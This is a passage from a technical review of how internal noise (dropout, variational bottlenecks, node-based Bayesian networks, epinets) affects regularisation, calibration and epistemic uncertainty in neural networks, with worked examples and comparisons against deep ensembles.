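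Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived this penalty for noise on the input and every hidden layer. They trained some networks with noise and others with the penalty added to the loss instead. The two groups had almost the same test loss throughout training, and both differed clearly from networks trained with neither. So the penalty accounts for most of the effect of small noise during training, at least in the small networks they used. It discourages functions that oscillate rapidly and acts most strongly on the layers nearest the output.

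Weight decay is not a simple replacement for this noise. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) shows that in networks of rectified linear units trained on squared error, dropout's penalty can grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the weight-decay penalty grows roughly linearly. Some ways of rescaling the weights also affect weight decay but not dropout.

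### Effects on margins and confidence

The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance from the nearest input that the network would classify differently. To a first approximation, Camuto and colleagues note, the margin is at least

(score of the correct class − next highest score) / (√2 × J)

where J measures how strongly the scores respond to small changes in the input. If the correct class leads by 4 and J is 2, the margin is at least 1.4. Halving J with the same lead doubles it to 2.8. Networks trained with noise on every layer had smaller values of J than ordinary networks, and their accuracy fell more slowly as Camuto and colleagues added noise to the test images.

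Noise also limits confidence. Suppose a training set has only two examples, one from each class, with hidden values of 1 and −1, and the network multiplies the hidden value by a weight w to get its score. Without noise, the loss keeps falling as w grows, so the network becomes more and more confident. Guo and colleagues blamed this process for overconfidence. If training adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the hidden value, some noisy values land on the wrong side of zero, where a large w makes the loss very high. The best weight is then 2, by Bayes' rule for two normal distributions. With the noise off, the trained network gives each example's correct class a probability of 0.88.

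The network can exceed this limit by moving the hidden values apart. At 2 and −2, the best weight is 4 and the probability is 0.9997. Fixed noise therefore limits confidence only if something else keeps the hidden values close together, as the rate penalty does in a VIB model.

Camuto and colleagues tested calibration on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of house numbers. Networks trained with noise had a lower ECE than ordinary networks and made fewer extremely confident predictions. Networks trained with the penalty instead of noise showed some of the same improvement. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because those networks had no noise to average over. But the networks had only two hidden layers, and the comparison did not include temperature scaling, which might have improved the ordinary networks as much.

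### What a low rate prevents

A bottleneck may also reduce overfitting by limiting how much the decoder can learn about individual training examples. A VIB model's average rate is an upper bound on the information its codes carry about the input. Identifying one image among 60,000 takes ln 60,000, or 11.0 nats, while identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 2.3 nats. If the rate is only slightly above 2.3 nats, the decoder can't learn a separate answer for each training image.

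This bound does not apply to the encoder, which sees the whole image. An encoder could memorise that a particular photograph of a cat is labelled "dog" and output a typical dog code, which fits within 2.3 nats. A low rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole model has not overfitted. Still, the ImageNet results of Alemi and colleagues suggest that compression helped there, since without the rate penalty their noisy layer barely improved accuracy.

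### Average log loss and log loss of the average

The usual training loss for a noisy network doesn't favour varied predictions across noise samples. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 under one noise sample and 0.5 under another. The log losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged prediction is 0.7, which has a log loss of 0.357. Dropout and VIB training minimise the average of the individual losses, but a user who averages the network's predictions cares about the loss of the averaged prediction.

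If both samples gave 0.7 instead, the average log loss would fall from 0.399 to 0.357, while the log loss of the average prediction would stay the same. Ordinary training therefore favours agreement between samples. It can increase agreement by shrinking the noise, if the noise is adjustable, or by making the later layers less sensitive to it.

Deep ensemble training doesn't reward disagreement either, since each network minimises its own log loss. Rame and Cord (2021) point out in *DICE* that the networks differ only because of their random starting weights and the randomness of training. But training one network has no effect on the others, so nothing in training makes them agree. Noise samples share the same weights, so every update changes how the network responds to all of them.

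One can train on the log loss of the average instead, by drawing S samples for each example and minimising

−ln[(1/S) Σₛ p(y|zₛ)]

The log loss of the averaged prediction equals the samples' average log loss minus a gap that grows as their probabilities for the correct class become more varied. If two pairs of samples have the same average log loss, the objective is therefore lower for the pair whose probabilities differ more. The objective also does less to make each sample accurate by itself.

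*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* tested a related objective called dropout boosting. It uses the same random masks as dropout and still updates only the current subnetwork at each step, but it computes the loss from the combined prediction of all subnetworks, which it approximates with a single scaled run. The combined prediction is the normalised geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions. For example, if two subnetworks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the combined probability is 0.75 and the log loss is 0.288. In 50 matched pairs of digit classifiers, dropout boosting was not significantly better than training without dropout, while ordinary dropout was consistently better.

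The paper treats this as evidence for the ensemble view of dropout, but the penalty explanation predicts the same result. The penalty arises because ordinary dropout computes a loss for each noisy run and then averages the losses. Dropout boosting in effect averages the scores first, which cancels most of the noise before it affects the loss. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that any exposure to noise helps, but is consistent with the view that dropout works by making every noisy run predict well on its own. It also suggests that giving the runs more freedom to differ in the training objective may lose much of the protection against overfitting.

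Forcing networks to make different predictions tends to make each less accurate. Rame and Cord avoided this by encouraging separate networks to learn different features instead. An additional network, the discriminator, receives one set of features from each of two ensemble members and learns to tell whether both sets came from the same image or from two images of the same class. The members are trained to make these cases indistinguishable, which removes shared details that are irrelevant to the class, such as the background. On CIFAR-100, five networks trained this way matched seven trained independently. However, these separate networks could learn different features, whereas all the noise samples of a single network have to use the same ones.

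### Separating training noise from sampling

A direct test would be to train one network with noise and one without, then evaluate each twice, once with the noise off and once by averaging its predictions over several noisy runs.

| | Noise off at test time | Average of noisy runs at test time |
|---|---|---|
| **No noise in training** | An ordinary network | Noise that the network has not learned to handle |
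| **Noise in training** | Any benefit of the penalty | Any benefit of the penalty and of averaging |

Sceptics predict a large improvement from the top left cell to the bottom left, but little more from the bottom left to the bottom right. Most studies cover only one of these steps.

The sceptics' second prediction holds up well for accuracy. On handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues compared an average over dropout samples with the usual single run, which keeps all units on and scales the weights. The average needed about 50 samples to match the single run, and with more samples it was better by much less than one standard deviation. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* removed sampling error by using networks with 20 hidden units and averaging over all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible masks. On seven two-class tasks, the error rate of the exact geometric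 mean did not differ significantly from that of the single scaled run. Using the arithmetic mean instead never changed the error rate by more than 0.75 percentage points.

The same paper also reports an experiment that averaged 360 digit classifiers trained separately, each with its own fixed dropout mask and its own random resample of the data. Their combined error was 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. Training a single network under changing noise therefore helped more than averaging hundreds of networks trained without it. However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the 360 networks because they used training settings chosen for dropout.

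These are all error rates, which can stay the same while the predicted probabilities change. Recent work on calibration has had mixed results. *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (Liu, 2026) compared several kinds of training noise in the last stage of an ImageNet classifier.

| Training noise | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 0.931 | 3.0% |
| Dropout | 76.4% | 0.942 | 3.3% |
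| DropBlock, which zeroes whole patches | 76.5% | 0.930 | 3.2% |
| Independent normal noise | 76.5% | 0.930 | 3.2% |
| Spatially correlated normal noise | 76.5% | 0.944 | 3.7% |
| Gaussian Chaos Noise | 76.4% | 0.934 | 2.0% |

None of the common kinds of noise improved calibration, which is evidence against the claim that training noise reliably reduces overconfidence. The noise may not have helped because a network trained on more than a million images already overfits less. Liu's own method, Gaussian Chaos Noise, multiplies the features by a smoothly varying random field of positive numbers, so it never deletes any of them. It cut the ECE by a third, but not the log loss. On corrupted images, it cut the ECE by 46% and the log loss by 3.3%. Liu warns that stronger noise can make the ECE look good merely by making the network severely underconfident.

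In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gardoș (2026) fine-tuned two networks to recognise AI-generated political images and tested the other step, from turning the noise off to averaging predictions made with it on.

| Prediction method | ECE, EfficientNet-B4 | Log loss, EfficientNet-B4 | ECE, ResNet-18 | Log loss, ResNet-18 |
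|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout off | 6.7% | 0.075 | 13.8% | 0.181 |
| One noisy run | 5.5% | 0.078 | 9.0% | 0.192 |
| Average of 20 noisy runs | 7.2% | 0.082 | 13.9% | 0.185 |
| Average of five separate networks | 6.4% | 0.080 | 11.5% | 0.194 |

Averaging 20 noisy runs was slightly worse than switching dropout off, on both measures and for both networks. This is weak evidence for the sceptics. The test set had just 600 images, of which EfficientNet-B4 misclassified 18 with dropout off. Even the ensemble of separate networks did not improve the log loss. Temperature scaling, which is usually reliable, roughly doubled the ECE of both networks, so the data or the fit may have been unusual.

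Gardoș also tested whether the spread of the 20 runs added information beyond their average. Among images with similar average confidence, those with a larger spread had more errors, but the difference was small and statistically unclear for confidence between 55% and 85%. It was significant only between 85% and 95%, and only for some ways of dividing the images into high and low spread.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a very different result for networks that label each pixel of an image. A single run without noise had an ECE of 24.5%, compared with 3.8% for Monte Carlo dropout. Averaging over altered copies of the input image gave similar improvements. Sampling had a large effect if the single run used the same dropout-trained network with the noise off, but part of the gap could come from training if it used a network trained without dropout. The paper's conclusion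 that estimating uncertainty requires randomness at test time is too strong. It assigns the single run an AUROC of 50% for its uncertainty score, but the entropy of a single prediction is also an uncertainty score, and in the FashionMNIST experiment it identified errors as well as VIB did.

There is less evidence about sampling with noise that the network wasn't trained with. Fort and colleagues took some of their dropout samples from networks trained without dropout, but they compared these samples with separately trained networks, which doesn't show how dropout would have performed if the network had been trained with it.

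### Noise as simulated corruption

Noise added during training can also prepare a network for unfamiliar inputs. Corrupting a photograph changes the values in the network's hidden layers, and so does the noise. A network that learns to give the right answer despite the noise may also handle corruptions that change these values in similar ways.

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues developed this idea in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022). A node-based Bayesian network multiplies the value of each hidden unit by a random number. Training learns one fixed value for each weight, as usual, and a probability distribution for the multipliers. Unlike the code distribution in a VIB model, this distribution is the same for every input.

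To see which corruptions the noise imitates, Trinh and colleagues drew a set of multipliers and recorded the network's output for an image. They then used gradient descent to find a small change to the image that would produce nearly the same output without the noise. On CIFAR-10, they compared two networks whose multipliers started with standard deviations of about 0.16 and 0.32. They applied 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity to a test image. In the network with more noise, the range of outputs that the noise produced covered more of the severe corruptions. That network also had better log loss at every level of corruption and on uncorrupted images.

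Ordinary variational training tends to shrink this noise, as one would expect from an objective that favours agreement between samples. Trinh and colleagues counteracted this by adding a reward for entropy, which is higher when the multipliers are more spread out:

loss = average log loss + KL(q ‖ prior) − γ × entropy of q

Here q is the distribution of the multipliers and γ sets the size of the reward. The full loss also includes a term for the prior on the weights. As γ increased, performance first improved and then declined. The best γ was higher for more severe corruption, so a network trained to handle heavy corruption did worse on clean images. Training averaged the log losses from four noise samples per example, so it still didn't directly reward samples for complementing one another.

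They also tested whether the noise prevents memorisation by giving some of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. As γ increased, the loss on the wrongly labelled images rose much faster than the loss on the correctly labelled ones, even when most labels were wrong. So the network was learning the general patterns without memorising the wrong labels, and its predictions on clean test images improved. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the noise reduces overfitting.

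In their main comparison, Trinh and colleagues used residual networks to test the node-based method against three strong alternatives. SWAG samples weights from a normal distribution fitted to the weights from the later part of training, cSG-HMC samples weights with a noisy form of gradient descent, and ASAM searches for flat regions of the loss without sampling. On CIFAR-100, the node-based networks had the best log loss and error rate. Their ECE was worse than the alternatives' on clean images, but as the corruption became more severe, it stayed below a certain level while the alternatives' rose rapidly. The results on Tiny ImageNet were similar, but SWAG did best on CIFAR-10.

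The CIFAR-100 pattern probably arose because heavy noise made the network underconfident on clean images, which left it better calibrated when corruption lowered its accuracy. The method also saves much less training time than expected. With four samples per example, it took about four times as long to train as SWAG, which needs roughly one ordinary training run.

Adding noise to the training images shows a similar trade-off. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), adding normal noise in all 100 passes through the training data raised the error on clean images from 25.7% to 43.4%. Adding it in only 20 passes lowered the clean error slightly, to 25.0%, and reduced the mean corruption error from 52.6 to 46.3. Here too, training noise improved robustness without an implicit ensemble.

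### Why both effects can be real

Defenders of sampling can accept all the evidence that noise reduces overfitting. The members of a deep ensemble are also trained with weight decay and other regularisation, and averaging still improves their predictions. The disagreement is therefore about how much averaging over noise samples adds once the network has trained with noise.

In the two-example case above, the trained network gave the correct class a probability of 0.88 with the noise off. Averaging many runs with the noise on lowers that probability to about 0.78. Training with noise has already limited the network's confidence, and sampling lowers it again. This improves calibration if the network is right about 78% of the time on such inputs, but worsens it if the network is right 88% of the time. Whether averaging helps can therefore differ between networks trained with the same noise.

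In Teye and colleagues' batch normalisation experiments, averaging 32 noisy runs gave a better log loss than switching the noise off in the same trained network. The improvement therefore came from sampling, not regularisation, although temperature scaling might have achieved it too.

Averaging over noise samples should matter most when the noise is still large at the end of training. In the VIB experiments on digits, averaging added little to the best model. Node-based networks are designed to keep their noise large, so averaging may contribute more to their results. Trinh and colleagues always averaged 30 samples in their main comparison, so running the same networks once with the noise off would show how much of the networks' advantage depends on sampling.

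## Whether the noise expresses ignorance or ambiguity

If a noisy network's predictions for an input vary between runs, the entropy split counts the variation as epistemic uncertainty, whatever the noise represents. Noise that represents missing knowledge should have two effects that other noise need not have. It should make predictions for related inputs vary together, because learning the label of one input would change what to expect for the others. It should also cause less variation as the training data grow.

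### Two labels for one drawing

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network may assign each label a probability of 0.5 because people are evenly divided about the drawing, or because everyone would choose the same label and the network hasn't yet learned which. The two cases differ only in the joint prediction, which assigns probabilities to combinations of labels, here the labels that two random people would give.

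| Labels from two people | People are divided | The network lacks data |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For a single label, both predictions have a log loss of 0.693. If both people answer "rabbit", the joint log loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 for the first prediction and −ln 0.5 = 0.693 for the second. If the two people disagree, the first prediction still has a loss of 1.386, but the second has an infinite loss because it assigned that outcome probability zero. Linking labels therefore lowers a model's joint log loss only if the labels do go together.

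*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows why the difference between ignorance and ambiguity matters for decisions. Suppose one coin is fair and another always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next flip, so predictions for single flips give no reason to try the second coin. But someone who wants as many heads as possible in ten flips averages five with the fair coin, and 7.25 by starting with the second coin and switching to the fair one if it lands tails. This strategy gives ten heads half the time and 4.5 on average otherwise.

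### Fresh noise and shared noise

A noisy network can make a joint prediction for two inputs in two ways. With E standing for the average over noise values z, they are

fresh noise: P(y₁, y₂) = E[p(y₁|x₁, z)] × E[p(y₂|x₂, z)]

shared noise: P(y₁, y₂) = E[p(y₁|x₁, z) × p(y₂|x₂, z)]

Fresh noise is drawn independently for each input, so the average product of the two predicted probabilities equals the product of their averages, however much the runs vary. Shared noise uses the same z for both inputs, which adds the covariance between the two probabilities to that product.

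Suppose half the noise values give "rabbit" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Drawing fresh noise for each label gives two "rabbit" labels a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Sharing the noise between the labels gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, which lowers the joint log loss from 1.386 to 0.892 if both labels are "rabbit". The disagreement term in the entropy split is 0.368 nats in both cases, so a large value isn't evidence that more data would change the model's predictions.

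A deep ensemble uses shared noise, where z is the choice of network. A network that favours "rabbit" for one drawing tends to favour it for similar drawings.

Dropout software usually draws a fresh mask for each image, but one can also use the same mask for all of them.

The local reparameterization trick of Kingma and colleagues draws fresh noise for each input, so it removes the correlations between the network's outputs for different inputs. One can train with the trick and restore these correlations at test time by drawing the weights once and using them for every input.

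VIB codes are harder to interpret. The code for an input is μ(x) + σ(x)ε. One could use the same ε for every input, but the resulting links between the codes of different inputs would be partly arbitrary, because training doesn't fully determine them. If the encoder used −σ(x) in place of σ(x) for half the images, each image's code distribution and the training loss would stay the same, but a shared ε would shift some pairs of codes in opposite directions instead of the same direction. Requiring σ to be positive rules out this change, but an encoder with a full covariance matrix has similar freedom.

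Depeweg and colleagues used a model in which a separate random input for each data point represented noise in the data, and uncertain weights shared by all the points represented missing knowledge. Under that scheme, freshly drawn VIB codes represent ambiguity. They may not measure it well, though, because the compression penalty largely determines their spread.

### Does the variation shrink as data grow?

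Osband argued in 2016 that dropout's variation does not shrink with more data, although ignorance should. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) restated the argument with a corrected derivation. Suppose a model estimates an average by adding up d equal numbers, and dropout at rate p removes some of them at random. The standard deviation of its predictions is then √(p/((1 − p)d)) times their mean. With ten numbers, a rate of 0.5 and a mean prediction of 3, the standard deviation is 0.95, whether the model has seen ten observations or ten million. If the observations themselves have a standard deviation of 1, the correct uncertainty about the average would be about 0.32 after ten observations and 0.0003 after ten million.

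Copying every training example any number of times leaves the average loss unchanged, so it also leaves the best dropout network unchanged. This can lead to bad decisions when a program repeatedly chooses between two options, using one random dropout run to compare them each time. The chance that dropout removes the units that favour the better option never falls to zero, so the program keeps choosing the worse one at a steady rate.

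Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed dropout rate is a problem and propose learning it. Their training objective pulls the rate towards 0.5, but this pull weakens in proportion to the number of examples. When they tested the method on noisy points from a straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also fell, and the estimated noise in the data approached its true value.

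This answers the claim that dropout can't respond to the amount of data, but it doesn't show that dropout responds by the right amount. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the noise in each unit relative to the unit's value, whereas exact Bayesian uncertainty about a straight line would shrink about 32-fold with a thousand times more data. The comparison is loose because the spread of the predictions also depends on the weights. Osband and colleagues replied in 2018 that learning the rate improves the approximation but doesn't guarantee how quickly the uncertainty shrinks or how close it is to the correct value.

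The copying argument also applies to a VIB model, because its loss averages the log loss and the rate penalty over the training examples. With β fixed, repeating every training example a thousand times would not narrow the codes.

However, the argument applies equally against ordinary deep ensembles. They also minimise an average loss, so with fixed weight decay, copying the data doesn't change what they learn. In the example of estimating an average, every member would converge to the same answer, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty even after two observations.

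Experiments that added new data instead of copies have had mixed results. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout as the training set grew. On handwritten digits, disagreement fell for both methods, as it should. On CIFAR-10, it did not fall steadily for either method, and it was low for large networks trained on few photographs, where it should have been highest. In wind power forecasting, *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026) found that epistemic uncertainty fell with more data and levelled off sooner for deep ensembles than for Bayes by Backprop, which learns a normal distribution for every weight.

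*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared two causes of variation between trained networks, the randomness of training and the random choice of training data. The randomness of training contributed more, and ensembles captured mainly that variation. The paper suggests that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. If so, much of an ensemble's disagreement comes from the training procedure and need not shrink at the rate that ignorance should.

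### Adding a fixed random network

Osband and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by adding a prior function, a second network with fixed random weights, to each ensemble member. The member's prediction is the sum of the fixed network's output and the trainable network's output. If the fixed network outputs 1.5 near a training point labelled 0, the trainable one learns to output −1.5 there. Far from the data, training does not force the trainable network to offset the fixed one, so members with different fixed networks give different predictions.

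In a small regression example, an ordinary ensemble fitted eleven points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. Adding prior functions made the ensemble uncertain away from the data. Each member also trains on its own resampled or noisy version of the data, so the members increasingly agree as the amount of data grows. For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

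The Neural Testbed measures how much such changes improve joint predictions. It generates two-class problems from random neural networks with two-dimensional inputs, and provides between 1 and 1,000 training examples. Because the true probabilities are known, it can measure how much worse each method's log loss is than that of a perfect prediction. The 2021 results for one label and for ten labels together were as follows:

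| Method | Accuracy | Excess log loss, one label | Excess log loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

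A hypermodel turns a random index into the weights of another network, and here it also uses a prior function. Stochastic gradient MCMC samples weights using noisy gradient descent. The distribution of its samples approaches the exact posterior, but the method needs far more computation.

The testbed applied each sampled dropout network to all ten inputs, so dropout benefited from shared noise. It still scored only about 1.5% better than a single network on joint predictions. The deep ensemble did no better, even with up to 100 members. Shared noise is therefore necessary for good joint predictions, but neither it nor separate training is sufficient. Adding prior functions and resampling reduced the excess joint loss by about a quarter.

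The test favoured prior functions because Osband and colleagues drew the ensemble's fixed networks from the same distribution that generated the problems. Someone working with real images has no such distribution to draw from. The ranking remained largely the same when the researchers generated problems with other activation functions and network widths.

They also tested how well the methods guide decisions. A program chose 50,000 times among 1,000 options with unknown payoffs, each time drawing one model at random and taking the option that model predicted would pay the most. This strategy, Thompson sampling, tries options more often while little is known about them. Methods with better ten-label scores lost much less reward, but single-label scores were not significantly related to performance.

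### The epinet

An ensemble with prior functions still requires training many networks. The epinet, which Osband and colleagues introduced in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, is a small network that gives one large network shared noise and a prior function:

logits(x, z) = base(x) + learned(h(x), z) + fixed(h(x), z)

The base is an ordinary classifier, and h(x) contains features from it, such as its last hidden layer. The index z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each value of z defines one function that applies to every input, so choosing z plays the same role as choosing an ensemble member. The fixed part is the prior function, and training adjusts the learned part to offset it where there are data.

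To make a joint prediction, one runs the base network once per input and the small added network, the epinet, with many values of z. For each z, one multiplies the probabilities of the labels, then averages the products over z. The epinet trains on the log loss of single labels, with random values of z. Its gradients do not flow back into the base network's features, so it can be added to an already trained network.

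Osband and colleagues call any network that takes such an index an epistemic neural network. They proved four results:

1. A model can have excellent single-label log loss and still lead to decisions no better than random ones. Suppose two labels are certain to match, but either value is equally likely, and someone wins a prize for guessing exactly one of them correctly. Guessing different values always wins. A model that multiplies separate predictions gives every pair of guesses a 50% chance, so it provides no reason to choose the winning strategy.
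2. Good joint log loss guarantees good decisions. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the excess joint loss is 0.02 nats, decisions based on the model's predictions lose at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 of the best possible expected reward.
3. An epistemic neural network can represent any probability distribution over a base network's weights, and also some distributions over functions that no choice of those weights can produce.
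4. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, an epinet trained on slightly perturbed labels approaches the exact Bayesian posterior as the index gets longer.

The third result means that noise can represent ignorance without corresponding to uncertainty about the weights. A VIB model with a shared ε would also count as an epistemic neural network, but its joint predictions wouldn't necessarily be good. The fourth result shows that single-label training can be enough, though only under strong assumptions about the data.

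### ImageNet results

On the Neural Testbed, an epinet made better joint predictions of ten labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, even though the epinet's total size was less than twice that of one network. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) confirmed that epinets matched large ensembles on the testbed with orders of magnitude less computation.

For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-50 networks. They compared ensembles of up to 100 of these with single residual networks of 50 to 200 layers, testing each single network with and without an epinet. The epinets used an index of 30 numbers and trained for 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the base networks.

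Adding an epinet made little difference to error or log loss on separate predictions. Ensembling helped, but a single larger network did better with the same number of weights. On joint predictions, the epinets beat even the ensemble of 100 by a wide margin, with fewer weights than two ResNet-50 networks. Joint predictions kept improving beyond 1,000 index samples, while separate predictions gained almost nothing from sampling. Even with 1,000 samples, the epinet accounted for less than half of the total computation.

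In the same comparison, Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs was slightly better than a single network on separate log loss and noticeably better on joint log loss, but worse than an ensemble that needed similar computation per prediction.

The joint test on ImageNet is less convincing than the one on the testbed because it gave every copy of a photograph the original's label. Two random photographs usually have almost unrelated labels, so the researchers filled each batch of ten with repeated copies of just two photographs. When a model is evenly split between two classes for a photograph, its loss on ten copies is 6.93 nats if it treats the labels as independent, but only 0.693 if it links them perfectly. A model therefore scores better by linking the labels even when people would disagree about the photograph. A second version cropped and flipped the copies but still gave them all the same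 label, and the results were similar.

On ImageNet, a method designed for noisy labels, which adds input-dependent noise to the logits, also came close to the ensemble of 100 on joint log loss. Osband and colleagues point out that it is mathematically a kind of epinet. But since a method for modelling label noise can do this well, the ImageNet score alone can't show that a model has separated ignorance from ambiguity. The Neural Testbed avoids this problem because it draws each label independently from the true probabilities.

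### Unfamiliar images

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) compared the same epinets with ensembles of up to 30 networks on three sets of difficult images.

The first set, ImageNet-A, contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Epinets improved calibration and greatly improved joint log loss, but their accuracy stayed below 10%, about the same as the base networks'. On artificially corrupted photographs, epinets again did much better on joint log loss, slightly better on calibration and no better on separate log loss. Larger ensembles were worse calibrated on these photographs.

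The third set, ImageNet-O, shows objects that belong to none of the training classes. Epinets detected these better than the base networks or ensembles did, but not much better than random guessing. The base networks and ensembles were more confident on these images than on familiar ones. The detection score was the highest averaged class probability, so the experiment did not test whether disagreement between index values would have worked better. Still, the epinets' large advantage in joint prediction didn't make their averaged predictions reliable on new kinds of object. Lu and colleagues suggest that epinets need a stronger prior to handle such objects, for example through altered training images.

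### Which uses need joint predictions

Many uses of uncertainty involve one input at a time, and for these, fresh noise works as well as shared noise. To decide whether a radiologist should check a scan, for example, a hospital needs that scan's averaged prediction and perhaps its spread, and neither depends on whether the noise is shared across scans. Accuracy, ECE, ordinary log loss and the usual tests for detecting errors or unfamiliar inputs don't depend on it either.

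Joint predictions matter when an outcome depends on several labels. Suppose a hospital's model has a 10% chance of being wrong on each of 100 scans. If the errors are independent, the hospital should expect 10 errors, with a standard deviation of 3. If the true error rate for all the scans is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, it should still expect 10, but the standard deviation is 8.5. A hospital that plans for independent errors could have far too few staff to correct them.

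Joint predictions also matter when someone chooses several experiments at once. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) used epinets to select batches of molecules to test as drugs. Ten nearly identical molecules may all look promising, but if one fails, the others probably will too, so a good batch includes different kinds. In preliminary tests on synthetic data, changing the epinet's fixed network hardly affected separate log loss but clearly affected joint log loss.

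Their best version trained this network to imitate random functions with plausible shapes, then froze it. In a search through 46,000 compounds, this version found equally potent molecules in a fifth as many rounds as a method that simply picked the compounds with the best predictions. Most of the compounds had artificial measurements, generated by a process similar to the one used to train the fixed network. Terray Therapeutics, the company behind the work, also reported up to ten times fewer rounds on its own library of real molecules.

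*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used uncertainty to choose which pairs of a language model's answers to submit for comparison. Its method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that used 200,000. A larger model simulated the human judgements. The tenfold reduction came from the whole algorithm, which also updated the model continually during data collection, so it doesn't measure the value of the uncertainty estimate alone. The estimate came from an ensemble of small output networks on one shared base, not from sampled noise.

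### What would settle the dispute

Ordinary datasets have one label per input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on such data can learn its total uncertainty but can't divide it into ignorance and ambiguity without assumptions about where the data came from. If each input has two independently drawn labels, a model can learn to predict pairs, and the correlation between its two predicted labels measures its ignorance. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains models on pairs for this reason, and notes that the epinet approach instead assumes that the data follow a distribution of a known form.

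The prior function matters so much because the designer has to decide how much of the variation should represent ignorance when the data can't determine it. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) builds that decision into the network by letting the epinet's index change only the mean prediction. A separate output, which does not depend on the index, gives the variance of the noise in the data.

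Researchers could test this directly with images that many people have labelled independently. They could train a VIB model, a dropout network, an epinet and a deep ensemble on increasing amounts of data, then measure each one's joint log loss on pairs of human labels for the same image, first with fresh noise for each label and then with the same noise for both. If the noise represents ignorance, sharing it should lower the loss when training data are scarce, and the advantage should fade as data accumulate. If it represents ambiguity, sharing it should increase the loss, because the model would predict agreement on images that people label differently. A first version of this experiment could use the Neural Testbed, where the true probabilities are known, but its published comparisons do not include a VIB model.

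## How many separately trained networks the noise is worth

Most published comparisons of internal noise with deep ensembles score one input at a time, so they do not test joint predictions. The question in these comparisons is how much averaging over noise helps, if it helps at all. It could help as much as adding a second separately trained network, or as much as adding fifty. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) measured this for the common methods, after first showing that the usual scores can rank methods in the wrong order.

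### Scores that can mislead

Log loss depends on a network's temperature, the constant that divides its logits, so a difference in log loss between two networks can come mostly from overconfidence that changing this constant would correct. Suppose that in a two-class task network A is right on 90% of images and always 99% confident, while network B is right on 88% and always 88% confident. A's log loss is 0.470 and B's is 0.367. Dividing A's logits by about 2.1 lowers its confidence to 90% and its log loss to 0.325, which is below B's. B can't improve this way, because its confidence already matches its accuracy.

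Ashukha and colleagues fitted a temperature for every method, including ensembles, before comparing log-likelihoods. They split the test images into two halves, fitted the temperature on one half, scored the method on the other, and averaged the scores over five random splits. On CIFAR-10, dropout and variational inference had looked clearly better than single ordinary networks, but once the temperatures were fitted, the ordinary networks roughly matched them on three of the four network designs.

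ECE counts random variation in each confidence bin as error, so even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero. If a bin holds 100 of that model's predictions at 80% confidence, its accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points. At 99% confidence, the typical difference is only 0.7 points. Two perfectly calibrated models can therefore have different ECEs, and a small difference between methods may not reflect a difference in calibration.

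The AUROC for detecting a model's own errors isn't comparable between models, because each model makes different errors. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 images wrong. Five of the errors are on blurry images, where it is less confident than on any image it gets right, and the other five are scattered evenly among its correct answers. Its AUROC is 75%. A better model gets the blurry images right, still with low confidence, and makes only the other five errors. Its AUROC is 47%, because the errors that were easy to detect are gone. This weakens the evidence that a deep ensemble predicts its own errors better than the Distance Aware Bottleneck of Apostolopoulou and colleagues. AUROCs for detecting out-of-distribution inputs don't have this problem, since every model separates the same two sets of images.

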